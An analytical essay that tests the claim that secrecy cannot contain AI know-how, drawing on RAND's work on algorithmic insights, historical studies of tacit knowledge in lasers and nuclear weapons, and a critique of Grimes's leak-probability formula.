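# Can secrecy contain AI know-how when most AI engineers work for private companies?

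## The claim and its premises

Private companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their employees, who can resign and join a competitor, have much of the know-how. Know-how here means everything people must know to build a system, both what they can write down and what they learn only by practice. Some people in government and in the industry want to keep it from rivals, above all China. Others think this is hopeless. They often argue that the United States built the atomic bomb in a secret wartime government programme, the Manhattan Project, and that AI has no such programme, so nobody can keep its know-how secret.

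What an AI company can hide depends on how it makes its systems. A frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) combines three inputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists them as computing power, data and algorithms. The computing power comes from large clusters of specialised chips. The data is mostly text, much of it from the internet. The algorithms are the model's design, the rule by which it learns, and the method for choosing and cleaning the data. A language model starts as a vast set of numbers with no useful content. During training, a program feeds it text, compares its guess about what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers so that later guesses improve. Further training, for example on people's ratings of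 answers, turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. The resulting numbers are the model weights. They fit in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without knowing how the company made it.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave a rough estimate of this effect in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. If he was right, they needed four times the computing power to make up for the know-how they lacked.

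### Who says secrecy is futile

The bluntest statement of the claim is an internal Google memo that leaked in 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in the newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer.

Sernau argued that because Google researchers regularly left for other companies, Google had to assume those companies knew everything it knew. OpenAI published little, he argued, but Google was already sharing its work with OpenAI through the senior researchers OpenAI hired away. "Until we stem that tide, secrecy is a moot point," he wrote.

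Sernau also thought that outsiders could do without Google's secrets. Meta had launched a language model called LLaMA in February 2023, and somebody leaked its weights within a week. Over the next month or so, hobbyists and university groups made it run on a laptop and trained improved variants, some for a few hundred dollars or less. Sernau argued that this outside work diluted the value of Google's secrets, however tightly Google held them.

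The memo is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Patel and Ahmad stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The outsiders whom Sernau admired were mostly adapting a model that Meta had already paid to train. Their work shows what people can do with leaked weights, but it is little evidence of whether they could have trained a frontier model themselves. Sernau's remark about secrecy is also conditional, and his first argument would no longer hold if a company could stop its employees from leaving in such numbers.

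So far, AI researchers have kept moving between companies. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai.

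Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the same scepticism to states. In July 2024 he rejected the idea that American companies should close their models to keep them from China, because he did not think it would work, and he called it unrealistic to expect the United States always to be years ahead (Sun, 2024). He had a commercial interest in this view, since Meta was then promoting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Fortune (2025) presented as a caveat to the company's new aims. By August 2026 Meta was planning to release some open models again (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

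### What Kissinger and Allison inferred from the nuclear case

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. They observed that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private entrepreneurs, technologists and companies are driving AI. Nuclear weapons are also physical objects that inspectors can count and that require a large industrial base, while AI's major advances "occur in the minds of human beings" and its deployment is hard to observe. They added that AI moves too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took.

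Their subject is arms control, and they make no claim about secrecy. They infer from the dominance of private companies that firms racing each other will give too little weight to the national interest, but not that the firms' employees will leak. They also infer from AI's conceptual character that limits on it would be hard to verify. Limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could check what the other was doing, and AI gives an inspector much less to check. They therefore propose a national commission in the United States, early talks between Washington and Beijing, and eventually an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

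To conclude from their comparison that secrecy is futile, a reader must also assume that knowledge held in minds leaks more easily than knowledge built into factories. That may be true, but activity that is hard for an arms inspector to see is also hard for a spy to see, so the same comparison could support the opposite conclusion.

Kissinger had leaned toward that view four years earlier. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in February 2019, the journalist Thomas Friedman asked him whether AI needed nuclear-style regulation. Kissinger replied that arms control depended on transparency, which would be very hard to establish for AI, and that therefore "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). He developed the idea with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and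 the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher in The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis*. They wrote that an adversary's ignorance would become a strategic advantage, which a government would give up by disclosing its capabilities in negotiations. But they warned that incentives favouring opacity could produce "absolute insecurity".

But they meant ignorance of the weapons and tactics that a country's AI had devised. A rival might know how to train a strong model and still not know what the other side's model can do. So Kissinger's remark does not refute Sernau, who was writing about methods.

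### The argument in numbered form

None of these writers sets the whole argument out, but its parts are easy to assemble:

1. Many people hold the knowledge needed to build frontier models.
2. Those people work for companies, which lack a state's means of enforcing secrecy.
3. The knowledge is easy to carry. A person can take it away in memory and pass it on in conversation.
4. Rivals can discover for themselves, or infer from what is public, whatever does not leak.

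Therefore secrecy cannot contain AI know-how.

Each premise sounds reasonable but needs qualification. "Many people" could mean everyone on a developer's payroll, or only those who know enough of a secret to give it away, who may be far fewer. The claim about what companies lack describes present arrangements, which a legislature could change. The claim about carrying is most plausible for an idea that can be explained in a few sentences. It is less plausible for tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, because a rival may have to hire the person, or a whole team, to get it.

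The contrast between private AI and the government-built bomb makes the argument feel compelling, but it supports only one of the four steps, premise 2, because private employment appears nowhere else. A government laboratory with thousands of staff and easily portable ideas would also have trouble with leaks, and even if it never leaked, a rival could discover the same method independently.

The structure of the argument favours the sceptic, because secrecy can fail in either of two ways. Premises 1 to 3 describe how knowledge gets out, and premise 4 describes how rivals work it out themselves. A defender of secrecy has to show both that a developer can slow the leaks and that rivals will not quickly find the same methods on their own.

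### The case for protecting the secrets anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued early and forcefully for secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, where he called on the United States to "lock down the labs". He agreed with Sernau about much of the situation. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties.

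He disagreed with the sceptics that this had to continue. He guessed that only dozens of people at a company need the key implementation details of any given breakthrough, even if more must know the general idea. The company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which make money from closely guarded mathematical strategies. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This is hearsay, and trading firms worry more about competitors than about foreign intelligence services. Still, if the stories are even roughly accurate, private companies can sometimes keep portable knowledge secret.

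Aschenbrenner thought companies could not protect their secrets from a determined state on their own. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that if China made the theft its top priority, it could probably overcome an all-out private security effort and steal the weights of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Cutting that probability to single digits would take something close to a government project. In his view, only a government has the authority to impose intense vetting and threaten leakers with prison, as well as long experience defending secrets against other states. He therefore accepted that premise 2 was true at the time and asked the government to change the situation.

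Aschenbrenner based his estimate of what is at stake on the trend in algorithmic efficiency. He put it at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that the computing power needed for a given result falls roughly threefold annually. At that rate, two years of exclusive progress would be equivalent to having a cluster of chips ten times larger, and four years to having one a hundred times larger. The calculation assumes that American companies would stay years ahead if they stopped leaking. Premise 4, which he gave less attention than spies, contradicts this assumption. He discounted the premise mainly on the grounds that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances and academic researchers no longer contributed much at the frontier.

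He also forecast that, without a change of course, key breakthroughs on the way to AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can hardly check the forecast, because a successful theft of ideas may leave no public trace. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. If so, the first three premises were a fair description of the companies at the time. That would not mean stricter measures must fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights, but call the problem "not intractable".

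### Denial and delay

Much of this disagreement depends on whether "contain" means denial, in which rivals never get the knowledge, or delay, in which they get it later than they otherwise would.

Suppose that in January a developer discovers a training method that halves the computing power it needs. If its security is loose, a rival hires someone who knows the method and is using it by March. If its security is tight, the rival has to work the method out itself, which takes until December. Secrecy doesn't keep the method from the rival in either case, but tight security delays the rival by nine months.

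The argument makes a strong case that secrecy cannot deny rivals a method permanently, mainly because, under premise 4, they will eventually find it themselves. To show that secrecy cannot usefully delay them either, it would also need to establish that leaks or rediscovery come too soon for the delay to matter, and none of the four premises covers timing. In his 2024 interview, Liang, who runs a company that publishes its models and methods, acknowledged both the limits of secrecy and the delay it can cause. He called the moats that come from closed development temporary, and said that there are no secrets in technology, "but replication requires time and cost".

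Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, uses an economic model to reach a similar position. After one developer has shown that a capability is possible, imitators can usually match it more cheaply each year because chips improve, methods become more efficient and know-how spreads, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls on chips, can delay the spread for a limited period but may never contain it permanently. Sytsma's framework is stylised and covers access to dangerous capabilities in general, so it does not estimate how long secrecy about methods would last.

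The value of a delay depends on its length and on how people use it. If a better method appears in June, the developer in the example gains little by keeping the old one secret until December. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful systems safe, while one to two months would mean a breakneck race with no margin. Sun reports that Zuckerberg, in the same July 2024 remarks in which he dismissed closing models to China, conceded that a lead of even a few months can "add up" over time to a significant American advantage.

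## What AI developers know and how easily it travels

Premise 3, that AI know-how is easy to carry, groups together model weights, algorithmic insights and tacit knowledge, even though they leave a company in different ways. Tacit knowledge includes an engineer's sense of which experiment is worth trying or why a training run has started to fail.

### Weights compared with insights

Model weights are too large to memorise. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, so a thief has to copy a file, and the developer can restrict where that file is kept. RAND's earlier work on weight security includes a rule that weights stay on servers and never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company could isolate its insights in the same way. Those insights are in code on programmers' own machines, in teams' documents and chat messages, and in the memories of researchers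 and executives.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets a finished model, while one who steals an insight gets a method they can use in every model they train afterward. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had obtained the core of this technique before anyone published it could have made each of its later models much more usable. An expert who has the weights can also work out some of the methods used to make the model.

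### What counts as an insight

RAND defines an insight as a method that improves a system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment, and counts both the idea and its working implementation. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes methods that are already public, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight), unless a company has built them into its own implementation.

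Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which a developer uses them. Pretraining and training-time insights concern the model's design, learning rule and data. They also include scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Post-training insights, such as learning from human feedback, improve an existing model. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering, for example by storing its weights at lower precision or having it reason step by step.

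Who could exploit a leaked method depends on which of these stages it belongs to. Post-training and inference methods are fairly cheap to apply, so a small team could use them on an open-weight model without training one from scratch. A better pretraining method is of little use to anyone who cannot afford pretraining.

### A one-line idea and a long program

RAND lists four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, who needs access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much outsiders can observe. Its transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. Two of RAND's examples differ widely on most of these properties.

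One is attention, the central operation of the transformer. For each word in a text, the model scores how relevant the other words are and mixes in more information from those that score higher. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the words. Multiplying Q by K gives the scores, and dividing by √d (d is the length of a row in Q or K) keeps them in a workable range. Softmax then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and V holds the information to be mixed.

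The other example is a custom training pipeline, the software a developer uses to turn raw data into a trained model. It cleans the text, divides the work among thousands of chips, and restarts the run when something breaks.

The table applies RAND's properties to both. Most of the entries are inferences from the properties rather than RAND's own findings.

| Property | Attention | Training pipeline |
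|---|---|---|
| Size | One line of mathematics | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Anyone who works on the model's design | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium | Memory, notes, code, the weights themselves | Code, settings, documents, the staff's experience |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer something from outputs and speed | Outsiders can see very little |
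| Transferability | Works for text, images, sound and more | Partly tied to the company's own chips and data |
| Shelf life | Still standard nine years after publication | Shorter, since parts change with each new model |

The attention mechanism is a clear example of premise 3. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Google published it in 2017, so it is an example of a portable idea rather than a leaked secret.

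Nobody could recite the whole pipeline from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that larger and more complex insights are inherently harder to steal, which is true of theft by memory or conversation but much less true of theft by copying. Fifty thousand lines of code at 40 characters a line come to about two megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph and half a million times smaller than the terabyte of weights. An employee willing to copy files, or a hacker with that employee's password, could take the whole pipeline in seconds.

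### Value and ease of defence

RAND found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This finding is expert judgement supported by examples. The study did not measure the value of any insight, so it could not calculate a correlation.

The judgement is still plausible, because a finding that took a lot of work to discover can be easy to pass on. Another of RAND's examples is the "Chinchilla" result, which showed that many developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Researchers have to train a great many models of different sizes to establish that, but an employee can explain it in one sentence. So a developer can't protect itself by guarding a few large assets, as it might hope to do with weights.

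A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief who lacks them could sell it. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. If a developer known for low costs needs that much equipment, a criminal gang or a small university group can do little with a stolen pretraining method.

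But defenders of secrecy mostly worry about large Chinese developers rather than gangs. These companies already have engineers, data and many chips. Liang estimated that better methods were a large part of what they lacked, so a stolen insight could be very valuable to them.

### What the laser papers left out

A standard reply from the sociology of science to the claim that knowledge travels easily is that some knowledge is tacit. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the idea of tacit knowledge to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain.

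Harry Collins had earlier looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later the five North American laboratories that had supplied them with the technique. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already made the simple version could make another in a few days.

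Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. The technique spread through twelve links, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period.

Many years later, Collins described one cause of failure in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor (a device that stores electric charge). Builders who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench. This made the wire to the upper electrode too long and gave it too much inductance, meaning that it resisted the sudden change in current that the laser depended on. Builders who had visited another laboratory copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, without needing to know why it was there.

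Personal contact didn't guarantee a working laser either, because the people who had one often didn't know which features mattered. They led one laboratory to think it had to machine its electrodes very precisely, which it could not do. Two other laboratories got their lasers to work without that precision. One filed the electrodes roughly by hand, and the other, an American laboratory, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

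Not all of this knowledge was tacit. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let others do it. Some of the failures were therefore due to ordinary secrecy, because authors had left things out on purpose. The problem with the wire could also be explained in a sentence once somebody had noticed it. Collins did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. He mentioned a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, which one American university was trying to follow, although it began by telephoning the authors.

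Even so, missing know-how can delay people for years. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration dies away in the crystal. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the measurement, and Collins thought a lack of tacit knowledge was part of the reason.

### Judgement in bomb design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons, the case most people have in mind when they talk about secrecy. They argued that if the world stopped designing these weapons and no new generation learned how, anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them to some extent.

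Their evidence included interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, designers in the late 1980s worked with computer programs of up to a million lines, but still relied on experience to judge which of the programs' predictions to trust. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer had tried to put all of this knowledge into a secret textbook but couldn't.

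The other part was the record of countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it, which took four years from the time it received the documents, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. They wrote a manual from memory, and their copy took five years.

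These durations are weaker evidence than they look because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The designers also had a motive to emphasise judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim that their judgement came from tests was a good argument against one. But he notes that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

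### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set up an experiment that in effect tested the opposite view. Its managers wanted to know whether a country with modest resources could design a nuclear bomb without access to any secrets. They called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published what the US government has released about it.

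Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon of military significance from unclassified sources. They could use the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help, but not classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might reveal whether the physicists were on the right track.

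Livermore had planned for one year, but the work took nearly three years and about three person-years. The team could have finished much sooner with a gun-type uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another. They chose plutonium implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They completed the design in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. Dobson later recalled being told that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Their report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device.

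This is good evidence that, by the mid-1960s, secrecy about the basic design could no longer keep a capable country from building the bomb. But the physicists Livermore picked were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and W. J. Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also had two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and they already knew that a bomb was possible. Outsiders can't check much of the rest because government reviewers have blacked out most of Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), including its main conclusions and what the team wrote about possible security leaks at the laboratory.

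Above all, nobody built the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), points out that a paper design is very little compared with producing the plutonium, casting the explosives and assembling the bomb safely. The laboratory estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost around $60 million and need several hundred staff to run them. Dennis's list of requirements in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also includes institutions able to manage a large construction project.

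So the experiment doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, who found that most of the difficulty was in practical engineering. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on. But the experiment counts against any suggestion that a newcomer must learn from an experienced designer to produce a workable first design on paper.

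### How far this carries over to AI

All of this evidence comes from lasers, crystals and bombs, so applying it to AI requires justification. I think the analogy is weaker in one respect than people who rely on it tend to assume.

One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed for reasons they never discovered. A copied program, by contrast, contains exactly the same instructions as the original, so a setting that an engineer found after months of failed runs will also work for a thief who has no idea why it is there. The thief therefore gets some of the results of the engineers' tacit knowledge, but not the ability to adapt the code to different chips or a larger model, or to diagnose a failure that the original engineers never met. This is an inference from how software works, and how much a rival would lose by lacking that ability is an open question.

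Hackers and document thieves can't steal know-how that remains tacit, because there is nothing to copy, but it leaves when people do. The laser study supports this directly, since people who had built the device could build it again elsewhere. The British bomb project suggests that people who change jobs take only the know-how from their own work. The Los Alamos veterans had worked in many parts of the laboratory, yet MacKenzie reports that none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

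One person could understand the practical work of building a TEA laser, but not that of a whole bomb programme. Training a frontier model looks more like the bomb programme, because different teams handle the data, the chips and the learning method. If the comparison holds, a rival that hires one researcher gets a compact idea in full but only a fragment of the practical skill, and would have to recruit from several teams to get the rest.

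The tacit knowledge a newcomer needs can also shrink. One way is what MacKenzie calls "black boxing", in which a machine takes over work that once required skilled people, and anyone can buy the machine. Iraq tried this before the 1991 Gulf War, buying vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and computer programs relevant to weapons. MacKenzie concludes from the Iraqi case that such purchases make the task easier but don't remove the need for tacit skill.

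Published code plays a similar part in AI. Public papers describe many of the techniques on RAND's list of examples, such as ways of splitting a model's training across many chips, so a newcomer no longer has to invent them. AI coding tools could help newcomers further if they can write and repair a training pipeline for people who have never run one. This is an argument by analogy with MacKenzie's machines, and neither his study nor RAND's measures the effect.

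Coding assistants could also make tacit knowledge easier to steal. An engineer who explains to one why a run is failing, and what usually fixes it, has written down what was previously only in his or her head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose security levels, the stricter of which would forbid coding assistants that run outside the company's premises.

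## How the number of people in the know affects a secret

Premise 1 is that many people hold the knowledge needed to build frontier models, but "many" could mean dozens or thousands. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any given breakthrough. A secret should be safer with 50 people than with 5,000, but it isn't obvious how much safer.

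In a widely reported paper on conspiracy theories, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to quantify how the number of people who know a secret affects its chance of leaking. He set out to show that faking the Moon landings or hiding a cure for cancer would involve so many people that somebody would soon have talked. His formula isn't specific to conspiracies, so it also gives a rough first estimate for a company's secrets.

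### From one person to a group

Suppose that N people are in the know, meaning that each holds enough of a secret to give it away. Each has the same small chance, p, of doing so in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that one particular person keeps the secret for the year is 1 − p. If people leak independently of each other, the chance that two of them both keep it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all N keep it is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is what remains:

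φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For example, 500 people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking give a φ of 39%.

To cover several years, Grimes treats leaks as random events that happen at an average rate of φ per year, much as cars arrive at a traffic light. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. In such a process the chance that no event happens in t years is e^(−tφ), where e is about 2.718. The chance L of at least one leak is therefore:

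L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes assumes that a single leak ends the secret. He also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which for an AI company would include theft by hackers.

As long as the risk is small, L is roughly N × p × t, so halving the number of people who know the secret lowers the risk about as much as making each of them half as likely to talk, or needing to keep the secret for half as long.

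### Three exposed scandals

Finding p is hard, so Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out of US government agencies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme for spying on internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun drew attention to the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin became available. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), after writing hundreds of letters about it to his superiors.

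Grimes assumed that by the time each scandal broke, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting L to one half makes tφ equal to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Solving for p then gives the lowest value consistent with that assumption:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.69/t)^(1/N)

| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 244,000) |
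| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 238,000) |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,100) |

The FBI figure is 60 times the PRISM figure. Both secrets lasted six years in Grimes's calculation, so the whole difference comes from the headcounts, which were 500 for the FBI and 30,000 for PRISM. But 30,000 was the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes knew that far fewer people would have been aware of PRISM. He used the larger number because it makes p smaller, which favours the conspiracy theorists he was arguing against.

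The science writer Martin Robbins objected that the true number could have been hundreds or even tens (*The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, 2017). If it was 300, p rises to about 1 in 2,400, higher than the FBI figure.

### 5,000 people compared with 50

Five thousand people is close to Anthropic's payroll, and 50 fits Aschenbrenner's "dozens". The formula gives these chances of exposure within five years:

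| People in the know | At the low p (PRISM) | At the high p (FBI) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |

The smaller group is much safer at either value of p, but the choice of p matters almost as much as that of N. Grimes calculated that up to 2,521 people could share a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure at the low p, but only 42 could at the high p.

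Over longer periods the results become hard to believe. Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2022) uses the low p to show that Grimes's argument is weak against small conspiracies. At that p, a group of 100 would have only a 4% chance of exposure in a century and would take about 7,327 years to reach 95%. At the high p, the chance over a century is 91%.

The 0.1% in the table is also misleading because Grimes got the low p by spreading one leak over all 30,000 NSA staff, most of whom probably had nothing to leak. Multiplying that p by only the 50 people who know a secret treats staff who didn't know the leaked information as if they had kept it secret. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the matching p gives those 50 people a risk of about 10% over five years, the same as the table shows for 5,000 people. A company that uses the formula has to count people the same way when it estimates p and when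 it applies it.

### Two faults in the mathematics

The paper originally miscalculated the risk for groups whose size changes. Grimes treated the final number of people as if it had been the number in the know from the start. When he applied this to a group whose members gradually died, the chance that the secret had already come out appeared to fall over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life.

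That March, Grimes fixed the error in a *Correction* (2016), which adds up the risk from moment to moment as N changes. His conclusions stayed the same because they concerned groups of constant size.

The corrected version is the right one for AI companies because they grow quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If its staff grew steadily to 5,300 over the next 21 months, the risk at the low p would be about the same as for a constant group of 3,120, the average of the two figures. People who resign still know the secrets they learned, so N for an old secret can exceed the number of current employees who know it.

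The other fault is still in the formula. Grimes uses φ, the probability of at least one leak in a year, where a Poisson process requires the average number of leaks in a year, which can be greater than one. Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula never puts the chance of exposure within one year above 1 − 1/e, or 63%, however large N becomes. This limit would apply even if a million people knew the secret and each had an even chance of revealing it.

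The cap depends on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes converted almost exactly the same low p to a weekly rate and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug-company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. With the yearly rate, reaching that chance would take about three years for the same group.

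A simple fix is to multiply together every person's chance of staying silent in each year, so that L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). For 5,000 people at the high p, this raises the five-year risk from 97% to 99.8%. The other three figures in the table barely change, so the cap matters mainly for large groups of unreliable people.

### How long the secret has to last

A secret in AI may not need to last five years. If rivals will find a method themselves in eleven months, its discoverer only needs to keep it secret until then. With the repaired formula and the high p, the chance of a leak within eleven months is about 67% for 5,000 people and 1% for 50. At the low p, it is only 2% for 5,000 people. So if the low p is right, rediscovery is a much bigger threat to the secret than a leak from a large staff.

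A developer also has many secrets. Suppose it has 100, each known to a separate group of 50 people. At the high p, about six of them would leak within five years, and the chance that none would leak is only 0.2%. Secrecy would almost certainly fail if its purpose was to keep every secret from rivals. But rivals could still be at a large disadvantage, because they would lack the other 94 or so unless they had discovered them independently.

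### What scandals can't show about technical secrets

Grimes could only use secrets that somebody had exposed. If nine other programmes of PRISM's size had also run for six years and stayed secret, the chance of exposure in six years would be about 10% rather than 50%, and p would be about seven times lower. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many such programmes there were. Grimes accepted that using only exposed secrets could bias p upwards, but he thought his other choices were so cautious that the true p was probably higher than his estimate.

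Three cases are also very few. When Robbins complained about this in the discussion on the journal's website, Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates of p were better than none. The economist Richard Tol answered that three were still too few to support any conclusion. Bauch's reply is a fair defence of publishing the estimates, but they differ by a factor of 60, so an AI company could not rely on them to decide how many people to trust.

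The three scandals also differ from technical secrets in why people reveal them. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all objected to what their institutions were doing. A cheaper way to train a model gives an employee no such reason to speak, but employees have other motives, including money, a better job and the pleasure of talking about clever work. Someone exposing wrongdoing usually goes to the press, while an employee with these other motives may take the secret straight to a competitor.

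Incentives to keep quiet differ too. Ross lists what a conspirator could lose by talking, including income, reputation and liberty. Employees of AI companies can have a lot of money at stake. IBTimes UK reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. About half of that value was in unvested options, which employees usually lose if the company dismisses them. This gives many employees a strong reason not to get caught leaking, but it may do little to stop careless talk.

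It is therefore unclear whether p for a training method is higher or lower than for a scandal.

### Leaks that achieve nothing, and leaks nobody notices

Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough doesn't fit even his own examples. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out before Snowden did. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he brought proof.

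Technical secrets are different because the recipient can test them. A rival who hears that a developer now trains smaller models on more text can test whether this works by training a few cheap models, so the informant doesn't need documents or even a reputation for honesty. But a leak about one part of a large training pipeline may be useless without the rest.

An AI developer may also never find out about a leak. Snowden's disclosures were published around the world, but a method passed to one competitor might never become public. An estimate of p based only on the leaks developers have discovered would therefore be too low.

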